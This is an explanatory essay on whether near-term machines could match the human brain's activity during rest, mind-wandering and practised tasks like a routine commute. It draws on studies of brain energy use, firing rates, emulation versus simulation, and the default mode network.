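# Whether near-term machines can match the human brain's activity during rest and routine

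## What the question asks

The human brain stays active when a person is resting, daydreaming or doing something they have done hundreds of times before. Neuroscientists use the term ongoing activity (also intrinsic or spontaneous activity) for the part of this activity that isn't driven by a current stimulus or task. Someone on a familiar twenty-minute drive home from work, for example, might be thinking about what to cook. Meanwhile, they make small corrections to the wheel, ease off the pedal before a bend, and brake if the car ahead does. By the time they park, they may remember almost nothing of the road. What would a machine have to do to match that person's brain during the drive?

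To match a driver's brain on a routine trip, a machine might have to drive the car, drive it while also thinking about dinner, or contain something like the electrical activity inside the driver's head, whether or not it can drive. These demands are very different, and it is easy to answer one while thinking about another.

*Inside the commuting driver's wandering mind* (Burdett, Charlton and Starkey, 2018) collected 587 reports of what eleven women were thinking at sampled moments during 110 drives between home and work. Their minds were wandering in 63% of the reports. They were focused on driving in only 15 to 20%, and in most of the rest they were thinking about nothing in particular. The sample is small, but Burdett's doctoral thesis, *Mind wandering during everyday driving* (2018), concluded from this and four related studies that on familiar roads, attention to driving briefly interrupts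 mind-wandering, whereas the usual theories treat mind-wandering as the interruption.

### Rest, mind-wandering and practised action

The phrase "low-attention state" covers three conditions that people often treat as one: quiet rest, mind-wandering, and a practised action done with little deliberate attention.

Researchers study quiet rest by having a person lie awake in a brain scanner with no task, usually with eyes closed. They call this the resting state. Raichle (2010), in *Two views of brain function*, defines it purely by what the person is doing and warns against confusing it with the state of the brain, which is never physiologically at rest and uses nearly as much energy then as during demanding work. Raichle presumes that people in the scanner mostly daydream, though daydreaming probably doesn't explain most of what the scanner picks up, since the same coordinated patterns of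 activity persist under anaesthesia and in early sleep.

Mind-wandering concerns the content of thought. Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, defined it for their participants as "thinking about something unrelated to the immediate task". Nine people drove the same dull stretch of simulated highway twice a day for five days, and whenever a tone sounded they pressed a button to say where their thoughts had been. They reported mind-wandering at 70% of the tones, and in about a third of those cases they had not noticed it until the tone. Just before they reported mind-wandering, scalp recordings showed stronger alpha waves (a rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second that tends to rise when attention turns inward) and a weaker brain response to the tone itself. Drivers held a slightly steadier position in the lane and made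 fewer steering corrections when their minds wandered.

Practised action concerns how a person carries out a task, whatever they are thinking about. For *Driving on familiar roads*, Charlton and Starkey (2013) paid people to drive one simulated road over 20 sessions across three months. Ratings of mental effort fell, and many participants ended up, in the researchers' phrase, "driving without awareness". The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the experiment, *Navigating Familiar Roads May Lead to Driving on "Autopilot"*, adds that by the seventh session drivers were less likely to notice that a building had vanished or a traffic sign had changed. But they got better at noticing missing lane lines. Practice seems to have narrowed what they noticed to the things that guide the car, rather than dulling their attention generally. Walking a daily route is probably similar.

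A driver thinking about dinner is mind-wandering while performing a practised action, and is not in the resting state. Findings from people lying still in scanners therefore apply to the driver only by inference.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes the standard picture of how they work. A neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that sends them. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and an electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. The spike lasts about two thousandths of a second, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. A neuron's firing rate is the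 number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives there can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage towards or away from its own threshold. Modellers often reduce the size of that push to a single number, the synaptic weight, and changes in these weights are a large part of how brains learn. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, the usual unit for counting the brain's operations. This picture leaves out, among other things, chemicals that spread widely and affect groups of neurons, direct electrical links between cells, and the non-neuronal cells called glia. How much these matter is unsettled.

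Almost everyone puts the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion, a figure from a 2009 study of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculates from those four brains that, if neuron counts follow a bell curve, the average for men could lie anywhere between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely found, of five older women, gives an average between about 61 and 73 billion, and no one has a good explanation for the difference. So 86 billion is a fair working estimate, but the data give little support for its second digit.

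About 16 billion of these neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, although counts for individual people differ by a factor of two or more. Most of the others, about 69 billion on the same count, are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain known mainly for coordinating movement. *Small but Mighty* gives a more cautious figure of over 50 billion for the cerebellum. A model of the cortex alone therefore omits around four-fifths of the brain's neurons, including some that presumably matter a good deal for a driver's practised movements.

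Synapses are harder to count, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion in total. That tenfold uncertainty is much larger than the disagreement over the number of neurons.

### How often neurons fire

Most neurons are quiet most of the time. In *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*, Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues (2024) recorded from 1,854 sites, each picking up one or a few neurons, in 28 neurosurgical patients navigating a virtual environment. The median firing rate was 2 spikes per second, and the middle half of the sample lay between 0.8 and 5. This is about as close to the driving case as human recordings at this level of detail get, though the electrodes covered only a few brain regions.

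Other figures are lower. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* gives 0.1 to 1.4 Hz as typical firing rates in the human cortex, though it cites some studies with averages of 4 to 7 Hz. The many small cells that fill the cerebellum fire spontaneously at around 0.5 Hz.

The older, higher estimates of average firing rates may be too high because of how researchers chose which neurons to record. For decades they advanced a single metal electrode through the tissue until they heard a neuron firing vigorously, then recorded that neuron. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) explains that this method selects for the most active cells. Recordings that avoid the bias show a few very active neurons and many that rarely fire. The average rate therefore describes almost no individual neuron, but it is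 still the right number for estimating the total number of spikes.

Average cortical firing rates seem unlikely to fall much when attention drifts. One 2016 study found no significant difference in these rates between waking and sleep, whereas deep anaesthesia cut them by more than 80%. A driver whose mind is wandering is much closer to full wakefulness than to sleep or deep anaesthesia.

These recordings reach a minute fraction of the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers all of it but detects spikes only indirectly. It measures the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that follows the activity of large numbers of neurons. Raichle writes that the signal tracks the summed electrical activity around synapses better than it tracks anything else. In one of Raichle's examples, the scanner took an image every 2.3 seconds, more than a thousand times the length of a spike.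 Most of what scientists know about resting networks in people comes from this slow, blurred signal, including what they know about the default mode network, a set of regions usually more active at rest than during demanding outward-directed tasks. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain. A machine's activity therefore cannot yet be compared with a complete recording of the brain activity it is supposed to reproduce.

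### Computers and artificial neural networks

The usual measure of a computer's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s does a thousand trillion of these every second.

An artificial neural network is a program made up of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the results, and passes on a new number computed from the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are networks of this kind. The vocabulary borrowed from neuroscience can mislead, because a unit's output resembles a firing rate more than a spike, and nothing in the unit corresponds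 to a neuron's dendrites or chemistry.

### Three senses of "match"

A machine matches a brain in computing power if it can do enough operations per second to do the brain's work. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone says what the bricks are for. We can ask how many bricks would carry the same traffic, and likewise how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would suffice for the tasks a brain performs, whether or not the brain does anything resembling such operations. Carlsmith's main estimates of that number span four orders of magnitude. Speed alone doesn't guarantee that a machine can do those tasks, because it also needs memory, fast connections between its parts, and software that somebody has to create.

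To match the brain's internal activity, a machine must go through the same states as the brain at a stated level of detail. The level matters because a model could reproduce the slow waves of the BOLD signal and get every individual spike wrong.

Matching in behaviour means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, by any method whatever.

The last two senses correspond roughly to the distinction between emulation and simulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took over from computer science. A simulation copies a system's outward results, while an emulation also copies the internal causes of those results. They give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x(t), which changes at each step according to a rule f that also takes in the inputs I:

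x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A system with state x and update rule f has output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, update rule F and output rule G, simulates the first if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. If the outputs match only because G compensates for a wrong F, the second system simulates the first but does not emulate it.

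Applied strictly, the definition is too demanding for any model of a brain. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so two copies that started almost identically would soon drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise. This concession is necessary for daydreams, because a machine should not fail for thinking of pasta when the driver thinks of soup.

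Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. The steering record of an uneventful commute holds even less, so we could learn almost nothing about what went on in the driver's head from a program that reproduced the record perfectly.

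Three imaginary machines show that, on the drive home, a machine could match the brain in one sense without matching it in another. A hall full of processors with no software installed might have all the computing power anyone thinks a brain needs, but it would have no thoughts and could not drive. An emulation accurate to the level of individual spikes, but needing a hundred seconds to compute one second of brain activity, would match the driver's internal activity, since a difference in speed does not count against an emulation. However, it would be too slow to steer and would leave the road at the first bend. A self-driving car could complete the journey without error even if nothing inside it resembled a brain at rest or a thought about dinner.

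The question also needs a limit on which behaviour counts. On a quiet evening the driver does very little, and a machine that held the lane and kept its distance would match nearly all of it. But Burdett and colleagues found that mind-wandering stops quickly when the road demands attention. That capacity is part of what the brain is doing even on evenings when it isn't needed. The driver can also say what they were thinking about when asked, which a driving program cannot. *Route familiarity breeds inattention* (2013), a simulator study in which people had to react to a braking car and to pedestrians, concluded that knowing a route makes driving worse. A machine that never missed a pedestrian would therefore drive better than the human but, strictly speaking, match them less closely.

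None of the three senses covers consciousness. Carlsmith explicitly excludes it from task performance, and a machine could in principle meet any of the three and still leave open whether it is conscious.

"Near-term" machines are those that exist in late 2026 or that people who build or forecast them expect by about the end of 2031. They include supercomputers and the brain simulations that run on them, language models and other AI systems, robots, and self-driving cars. A machine that would need a complete scan of a human brain counts only if the scan is also likely by then.

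## The brain's energy use at rest

An adult's brain accounts for about 2% of body weight and about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest. A demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. These figures were an important reason neuroscientists came to think that the brain's ongoing activity matters, but they are much weaker evidence about how much the brain computes.

### How researchers measured it

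*The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism* (Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues, 1955) studied 13 healthy young men, all students or faculty members, to test whether thinking uses extra energy. Each man breathed a little nitrous oxide through a face mask. The brain absorbs this gas from the blood, so comparing its level in blood entering and leaving the brain over ten minutes gives the rate of blood flow. Multiplying this rate by the drop in the blood's oxygen content gives the brain's oxygen consumption, a good proxy for its energy use.

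The researchers measured the men's oxygen consumption at rest and again while reading arithmetic problems aloud to them. The mask prevented the men from speaking, so every answer was a whole number from one to five, which they showed on their fingers. A new problem followed immediately. Scalp recordings from six of the experiments shifted to faster, weaker rhythms during the arithmetic, a sign that the men were concentrating. Oxygen consumption was the same in both conditions.

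The measured change was zero, not 5%, and Sokoloff and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the result. At "rest" these men consumed 4.0 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute, against 3.3 in a separate group of rested young men. Many were nervous about how they would do (one froze and couldn't answer even the simplest problem), and the researchers suspected that anxiety had raised the men's oxygen consumption before the arithmetic began. They also offered several explanations for the lack of change. Thought might need no additional energy, or the brain might use its energy more efficiently while thinking. Quieter regions might offset busier ones, or the cells involved might be too small a part of the brain for a crude whole-brain measurement to detect.

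Testing the last two explanations required measuring individual brain regions, which positron emission tomography (PET) made possible. A PET scanner tracks a radioactive tracer. One common tracer is a modified form of glucose, the brain's main fuel. Cells absorb it but cannot finish breaking it down, so it builds up wherever glucose use is high. Local changes can be large. In the visual cortex, glucose use rises by about 50% between darkness or closed eyes and a rich flickering display, according to *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003).

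Most tasks raise the brain's energy use only slightly. Marcus Raichle's group at Washington University in St. Louis compared PET scans taken during tasks with scans taken at rest. Raichle's 2010 review, *Two views of brain function*, reports that regional changes in blood flow are often no more than 5% of resting flow, and that they become visible only after researchers subtract the resting images from the task images and average across people. The rise for the whole brain should be smaller still. *The Brain's Dark Energy* (Raichle, 2006) suggests that responding to events from moment to moment could account for only 0.5 to 1.0% of the brain's energy use. The usual figure of 5% is therefore towards the top of Raichle's range. Blood flow is also an imperfect measure of energy use, because it rises much more than oxygen consumption does during a task.

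The brain's energy use varies more over an ordinary day than it does between rest and a hard task. The whole brain's oxygen use rises by almost 20% between morning and late evening, according to measurements in Raichle's 2010 review. A commuter's brain may well use more energy on the evening drive home than it did on a hard problem at nine that morning.

### What recent work adds

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the newer evidence and keeps the estimate of about 5% for goal-directed thought, citing earlier work for it. The newer studies are more informative about where the extra energy goes. Some scan people with PET and MRI at the same time, and recent PET methods can track glucose use minute by minute, where older ones gave a single image per person.

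Simple visual tasks use less energy than tasks involving emotion or social judgement, mostly because the latter involve more of the brain. Regions at the front and sides of the brain that support complex thought also use up to 67% more energy for signalling than regions for sensation and movement, even at rest. *The human brain's energy puzzle* (Dolan, 2023) reports roughly this from a study in *Science Advances*.

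A region's glucose use is also related to its functional connectivity, the degree to which its activity rises and falls together with that of other regions. Researchers often treat functional connectivity as an indirect sign that regions are exchanging information. Regions with many strong connections, called hubs, use more glucose than others. In one of the combined scanning studies that Jamadar and colleagues describe, glucose use at rest was associated with connectivity only within a network that directs attention outwards. During a demanding task, it was also associated with connectivity between that network and the visual system. Most of this change occurred between rest and the easiest version of the task, and harder versions added little.

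If the same is true of practised tasks, the brain might organise its energy use during a familiar drive more as it does during difficult work than while lying still. The study didn't test practised tasks, so this is a guess.

Researchers still disagree about whether mental effort uses extra energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort*, a 2024 review, describes two camps. One cites steady blood glucose levels during mental work, while the other cites glucose depletion in specific regions of animals' brains and local increases in human scans. Much of this disagreement disappears if a clear local increase can be a tiny part of the brain's total energy use.

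### The "dark energy" argument

Raichle called the brain's unexplained energy use its dark energy, after the astronomers' term. If responding to the world adds at most a few per cent to the brain's energy use, 95% or more must go on something else. Raichle argues that this is not just upkeep, because on several estimates 60 to 80% of the brain's energy supports communication among neurons and their supporting cells. Most of that communication must therefore continue regardless of the task.

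Daydreaming seems unlikely to account for most of the brain's energy use at rest. Raichle argued in 2006 that spontaneous thoughts probably use no more energy than responses to an experimenter's stimuli, which use very little. So most of the energy must support something that continues whether or not the person is thinking about anything in particular.

According to Raichle, about 10 billion bits of information reach the retina each second, but only around 6 million leave the eye and 10,000 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. Fewer than 10% of the synapses in that layer carry incoming visual signals. The brain has to fill in the rest, and Raichle proposes that its ongoing activity maintains the information it needs to interpret and predict events. Referring to prediction, he told VUMC News (2006), "We spend most of our brain's (energy) budget on doing that."

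The weakest step in this argument is the 60 to 80% figure. In the technical papers, it is the share of energy that supports signalling of every kind. In *The Brain's Dark Energy*, a popular article published in Scientific American in 2010, Raichle describes it as energy used in circuits "unrelated to any external event". That claim is narrower, because it should exclude signals that carry what the eyes see. In *The restless brain* (2015), Raichle advises treating the estimate with caution because most of the cortex's ongoing electrical activity consists of small voltage changes that never trigger a spike, early calculations of the energy used by spikes fell far short of explaining the total, and neurons may use a good deal of energy rebuilding their own proteins.

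### "Twenty times the energy"

The *Scientific American* article begins with a person dozing in a lounge chair who swats a fly. It also makes the long-lived claim that the brain's "default mode" consumes about 20 times the energy that the brain uses to respond to the fly.

The factor of 20 appears to be the inverse of the 5% figure, since 100 divided by 5 is 20. It compares everything the brain uses at baseline with the small extra amount it uses for the response. If the dozing brain uses 100 units, the fly-swatting brain uses at most about 105, so the claim doesn't mean that daydreaming takes 20 times as much energy as thinking. The ratio also varies widely with the assumptions used. With Raichle's lower estimates of 0.5 to 1.0%, it would be 100 to 200. If we counted only the 60 to 80% of baseline energy that supposedly goes to signalling, and kept the 5% rise, it would be 12 to 16.

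The name "default mode" also causes confusion. Raichle uses it to mean the ongoing activity of all the brain's systems, including the default mode network, but some readers have attributed the energy use of all that activity to the network alone. An annotated copy of Raichle's 2006 article quotes a 2014 psychology textbook that attributes "upwards of 90%" of the brain's energy use to the default mode network. That can't be right, because the network consists mainly of areas of the cortex, and Lennie estimates that the entire neocortex (nearly all of the cortex) uses 44% of the brain's energy.

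### What the cells are paying for

A neuron at rest is like a charged battery. It keeps sodium ions mostly outside its membrane and potassium ions mostly inside. Spikes and incoming signals at synapses let some of these ions flow the other way, and a molecular pump then moves them back. Each pump cycle moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, using one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells make from glucose. Ions also leak across the membrane without spikes or incoming signals, so staying charged (maintaining the "resting potential") takes energy too. The neuron's other uses of energy, such as replacing worn-out proteins and moving materials along the axon, are called housekeeping.

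Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used anatomical and physiological data to add up these costs for rodents. Grey matter is the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses, while white matter consists mainly of long insulated axons. The table compares Attwell and Laughlin's budget with Lennie's for the human cortex and with Jamadar and colleagues' more recent figures for grey matter. The first column breaks down only signalling costs, including the cost of maintaining the resting potential, while the other two break down total energy use.

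| Share of energy | Rodent grey matter, Attwell and Laughlin | Human cortex, Lennie | Grey matter, Jamadar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 13%, with synapses | 9% |
| Synapses | 37% | included above | 61% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 38% | 20% |
| Housekeeping | not counted | about half | 11% |

Some of the disagreement arises because the rodent energy budget assumes that neurons fire four times a second, as BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms* notes, and a higher firing rate makes spikes a larger share of energy use. The budget also overestimated the energy used per spike. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, later measurements found that sodium entry during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum, while recycling the packets of chemicals released at synapses may use more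 energy than the older budgets allowed.

The gap between the last two columns is harder to explain. Synapses and spikes use 70% of the energy in one and 13% in the other, which is Lennie's best estimate for the human cortex. Raichle's 2010 review cites Lennie's paper among its sources for the 60 to 80% range, but Lennie's figure is far below that range and reaches only 51% even with resting potentials included. White matter also lowers the whole-brain average, because only 18% of its energy goes to signalling.

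### From energy to a ceiling on firing

Lennie used the cortex's fuel supply to calculate how many spikes it can sustain. Scans show that a gram of human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, and the cortex weighs about 475 grams, so it produces 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute. Blocking the sodium-potassium pump in experiments reduces energy use by about half, so pumping uses 1.7 × 10^21 of these molecules. Keeping neurons and glia charged takes 1.3 × 10^21 of that. The remainder, about 3.9 × 10^20 after rounding, is available for undoing the effects of spikes.

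Lennie then scaled up Attwell and Laughlin's costs to a human neuron, which has longer branches than a rat's and about 17,500 synapses. One spike costs 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. Most of that goes on its effects at other neurons' synapses, and about a third on carrying the pulse along the axon. The pump's share is 2.2 billion. With 19 billion cortical neurons and 60 seconds in a minute,

3.9 × 10^20 / (60 × 2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per neuron per second,

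or about one spike every six seconds. Using the newer count of 16 billion cortical neurons gives 0.18. Stretching several assumptions at once in the direction that makes spikes cheaper, Lennie gets 0.94.

The estimate is sensitive because it depends on the small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining resting potentials takes 20% less energy than Lennie thought, the ceiling rises from 0.16 to about 0.26. Even if carrying the pulse took no energy, the ceiling would be only about 0.27, so correcting the energy estimate for spikes matters less than one might expect. Recordings from human cortex typically give averages between 0.1 and 1.4, so Lennie's best estimate falls near the bottom of the observed range and the generous one falls inside it.

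It is more certain that neurons fire rarely on average than exactly how often they fire. Even on Lennie's generous assumptions, an average of 3.1 spikes per second in the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, so the human cortex can't be firing at the four per second of the rodent budget. Lennie counts 10 spikes in a fifth of a second as a strong signal and calculates that only about 1 neuron in 312 could be sending one at any moment. If the total energy supply is nearly fixed, a region that becomes busier must use energy that other regions would have used. That is one possible reason why attention is limited, and it fits the finding that some regions become less active during demanding tasks.

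### What 19 watts could buy

The brain consumes about 77 milligrams of glucose a minute. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 16 kilojoules, so the brain uses roughly 20 watts, the figure usually quoted. Jamadar and colleagues give 17 watts. If someone's brain uses 20 watts during difficult arithmetic, and the arithmetic accounts for 5% of that, the task uses 1 watt and the brain would use the other 19 without it.

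If we apply Jamadar and colleagues' grey-matter percentages to all 19 watts, synapses use about 11.6 watts, spikes 1.7, resting potentials 3.8 and housekeeping 2.1. Signalling, meaning synapses and spikes, then uses a little over 13 watts. This is an overestimate, because white matter signals less than grey matter. If a quarter of the energy went to white matter, signalling would use about 11 watts. Either way, ongoing signalling would use more than ten times as much energy as the arithmetic, as the dark energy argument requires.

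In Lennie's budget, by contrast, the cortex would receive 44% of the brain's 19 watts, or about 8.4 watts, and use only 1.1 of them for spikes and their effects. An extra watt used for cortical spikes would then nearly double the amount of spiking. A 5% rise in energy use could therefore be a large change in signalling, and the cortex's ongoing spiking would use about as much energy as the task does. So whether the task adds only slightly to a much larger ongoing process depends heavily on which cell-level budget is right, and that isn't settled for the human brain.

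### From energy to computation

Each spike uses a minimum amount of energy, so if we know a brain's energy supply, we can calculate the maximum number of spikes it can send. This limit is much tighter than the one physics sets on computation per joule, but we can't infer from it what the spikes accomplish.

The usual argument that the brain's ongoing signals are useful is evolutionary. *Neuroscience of Behavior*, a 2025 paper, argues that such high energy use would be unlikely to persist through evolution unless it brought a clear benefit. This seems right about the baseline as a whole, since an animal with the same abilities on half the fuel would presumably have done better. But it doesn't follow that the ongoing signals compute predictions, or anything else. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work in which background activity keeps neurons close to the point of responding. A brain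 with much sparser activity would save energy but respond slowly when a task began. On this view, some of the energy the driver's brain uses on an uneventful road keeps it ready to react quickly to brake lights. A machine that could react just as quickly without constant background activity wouldn't need to copy that activity to match the driver's behaviour.

The brain's energy use also depends very little on what its activity encodes. Two patterns with the same number of spikes in the same kinds of neurons use about the same energy, even if one encodes a shopping list and the other encodes nothing. The brain could therefore be computing something quite different during a hard task, even though its energy use rises only slightly.

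Much of the brain's energy may go to moving signals. Jamadar and colleagues report that long-distance communication in the brain uses up to 35 times as much energy as computation in local circuits. An audit of the human cortex estimates that the computation itself uses about 0.2 watts of ATP. If that is roughly right, most of the brain's 20 watts goes to sending pulses through living tissue, and a machine built from other materials would use a different amount of energy to move signals for the same computation.

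## What the brain does when attention is low

Measurements of energy use show that most of the brain's activity continues whether or not a person is concentrating, but they don't show what the activity is for. Hans Berger, who introduced scalp recordings of the human brain's electrical activity in 1929, believed that thinking hard adds only a little to the work the cortex does all the time. Raichle recounts this and notes that later researchers mostly averaged out the ongoing activity to see the small, predictable response to a task. Interest in the ongoing activity grew sharply after brain scans revealed regions that become less active when a task begins.

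### How researchers found the default mode network

In the mid-1990s Raichle noticed that an area in the middle of the back of the brain became less active during many different tasks. He put the scans in a folder marked MMPA, for "medial mystery parietal area", and did nothing more with them for several years. *Common Blood Flow Changes Across Visual Tasks* (Shulman, Fiez and colleagues, 1997) provided the systematic evidence by reanalysing nine PET studies with 132 participants in total. In each study, people either judged something about an image or simply looked at it. The team had hoped to find a single system that became busier whenever people paid attention. They found no such system, but they did find a set of regions where blood flow fell during the tasks, largely regardless of what the task was.

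Lower activity during a task than during rest could mean that the task suppresses these regions or that rest activates them, and it wasn't obvious which was right. If people who are "just looking" are daydreaming, the daydreaming might activate these regions and the task might only interrupt it. Similarly, the psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen writes in *A Journey into Chaos* (2011) that the usual resting instructions were much the same as those for free association, in which a person relaxes and thinks about whatever comes to mind.

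Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, tried to settle the matter with measurements of blood oxygen. Because blood flow rises much more than oxygen consumption when a region becomes busier, the region takes up a smaller share of the oxygen that reaches it. This share is the oxygen extraction fraction:

oxygen extraction fraction = oxygen used / oxygen delivered

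An activated region should therefore have a lower extraction fraction than the rest of the brain. The researchers measured it with PET in two groups of 19 adults who lay awake with their eyes closed. At the back of the midline, where the mystery area was, the first group's blood flow was 37% above the brain's average and its oxygen use was 40% above, but the extraction fraction was within 1% of the average. None of the 13 regions chosen from Shulman's analysis differed significantly from the average in either group. Almost all the significant differences were in visual areas, where the fraction was higher than average, as expected if those areas were less active than usual with the eyes closed.

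Raichle and colleagues concluded that the regions in Shulman's analysis have steady activity that demanding tasks temporarily suspend. They called this the brain's default mode.

In *Does the brain have a baseline?* (2007), Alexa Morcom and Paul Fletcher replied that rest isn't a special state. They accept Raichle's point about oxygen supply and demand, but object that neural activity varies widely across the brain even where the two are in balance, so the balance doesn't show that the neural activity is special. The argument has another gap, because the 2001 paper defines activation as a brief departure from equilibrium. If someone daydreamed steadily through the whole scan, blood flow might well settle into balance with oxygen use, and the daydreaming wouldn't register as activation. The oxygen result therefore makes it unlikely that rest briefly activates these regions, but it is compatible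 with people being busy thinking.

Another line of work looked at fluctuations in the fMRI signal that researchers had treated as noise. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* (2010) describes how Bharat Biswal and colleagues took 512 images of a resting brain, one every quarter of a second. They chose a point in the motor cortex that had responded to finger-tapping in an earlier scan, and looked for other places where the signal rose and fell in step with it. It did so in other regions that control movement, in waves that each lasted more than ten seconds, though nobody was moving. This was the first use of functional connectivity in resting scans.

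Greicius, Krasnow and colleagues (2002), in *Functional connectivity in the resting brain*, applied the method to the default regions and found that they, too, fluctuate together. Fox, Snyder and colleagues, in *The human brain is intrinsically organized into dynamic, anticorrelated functional networks*, then identified two opposed networks in resting scans. Regions in one usually become more active during demanding tasks, while regions in the other become less active. The default mode network is one of several resting networks, with others for vision, hearing, movement and deliberate control.

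### The regions and their contributions

Much of the network lies on the inner surfaces of the brain, where the two hemispheres face each other. These inner regions include the posterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring precuneus, towards the back, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The rest of the network includes the angular gyri, on the sides of the brain towards the back, and parts of the temporal lobes.

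*The Journey of the Default Mode Network*, a 2025 review, associates the medial prefrontal cortex with thoughts about oneself and decisions that involve emotion. It also associates the posterior cingulate and precuneus with retrieving memories and combining them with sensory information. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a 2026 review, describes a common model in which these midline areas form a core that links two subsystems. One, in the inner temporal lobes, supports remembering events and imagining past or future scenes. The other, in the upper medial prefrontal cortex, supports thinking about other people's minds. Regions on the sides of the frontal and temporal lobes process the meanings of words and objects, according to *A double dissociation between semantic and spatial cognition* (2025).

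Newer work divides the network by the direction in which signals travel. *Sender–receiver subdivisions of the default mode network in perceptual and memory-guided cognition* (Zhang, Paquola and colleagues, 2026) builds on an anatomical study, *The architecture of the human default mode network* (Paquola, Garber and colleagues, 2025). Some parts of the network mainly receive input from the rest of the cortex, and others mainly send output to it. Both kinds occur in all three parts of the older model. The senders have stronger links to visual and movement areas, which is surprising because the network is often thought of as detached from the outside world.

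That reputation depends partly on the tasks researchers chose. In all nine of Shulman's studies, people attended to a picture in front of them. In *Shaped by the Past* (Konishi, McLaren and colleagues, 2015), people decided where a shape was. Activity in the posterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex fell when the shape was in view and rose when people had to remember its position on the previous trial. Zhang and colleagues asked 28 people to say whether a picture showed a face, a scene or an object, either while they could see it or from memory. Of the brain areas that were more active when people relied on memory, 41% were in the default mode network. "Default" is a poor name for this network because people also use it to do tasks correctly.

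A fall in the BOLD signal also doesn't always mean neurons have become less active. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured the BOLD signal and oxygen consumption in 40 people while they did mental arithmetic, remembered events from their own lives, or did a simple control task. In about 40% of the places where the BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction, particularly in the default mode network.

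Some areas, most of them in the network, responded to both arithmetic and memory. While people were remembering, the signal in these areas rose by 0.32% and oxygen use rose by 3.5%. During arithmetic the signal fell by 0.29%, yet oxygen use was still 1.7% higher than in the control task. Blood flow barely changed during arithmetic, so the tissue must have taken more oxygen from about the same amount of blood.

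During some tasks, the BOLD signal in a brain region can fall without a fall in glucose use. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) found that glucose use in the posterior cingulate increased while people sorted cards by changing rules, even though the BOLD signal there didn't rise and in places fell. *Mapping dynamics in neuronal activation and molecular connectivity with functional PET* (2026) reports that the BOLD signal in the back of the default mode network falls during working-memory tasks and music while glucose use holds steady or increases, but that both fall when people play Tetris. One possible explanation is that inhibitory neurons, which suppress other neurons' firing, use energy while lowering the BOLD signal. This seriously complicates matching a machine to the brain's internal activity, because a model fitted closely to BOLD recordings could reproduce a drop in activity that,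 in some regions, may not have happened.

### Proposed jobs for ongoing activity

Researchers have proposed several functions for the brain's ongoing activity, and it could serve most of them at once. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The best direct evidence for memory replay comes from rats. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming new memories, each fire when the animal is in a particular place. Foster and Wilson (2006), in *Reverse replay of behavioural sequences in hippocampal place cells during the awake state*, recorded these cells while rats ran along a track and then paused. During the pauses, the cells fired again in reverse order and much faster than during the run. This kind of replay may help move new memories into longer-lasting storage, a process called consolidation.

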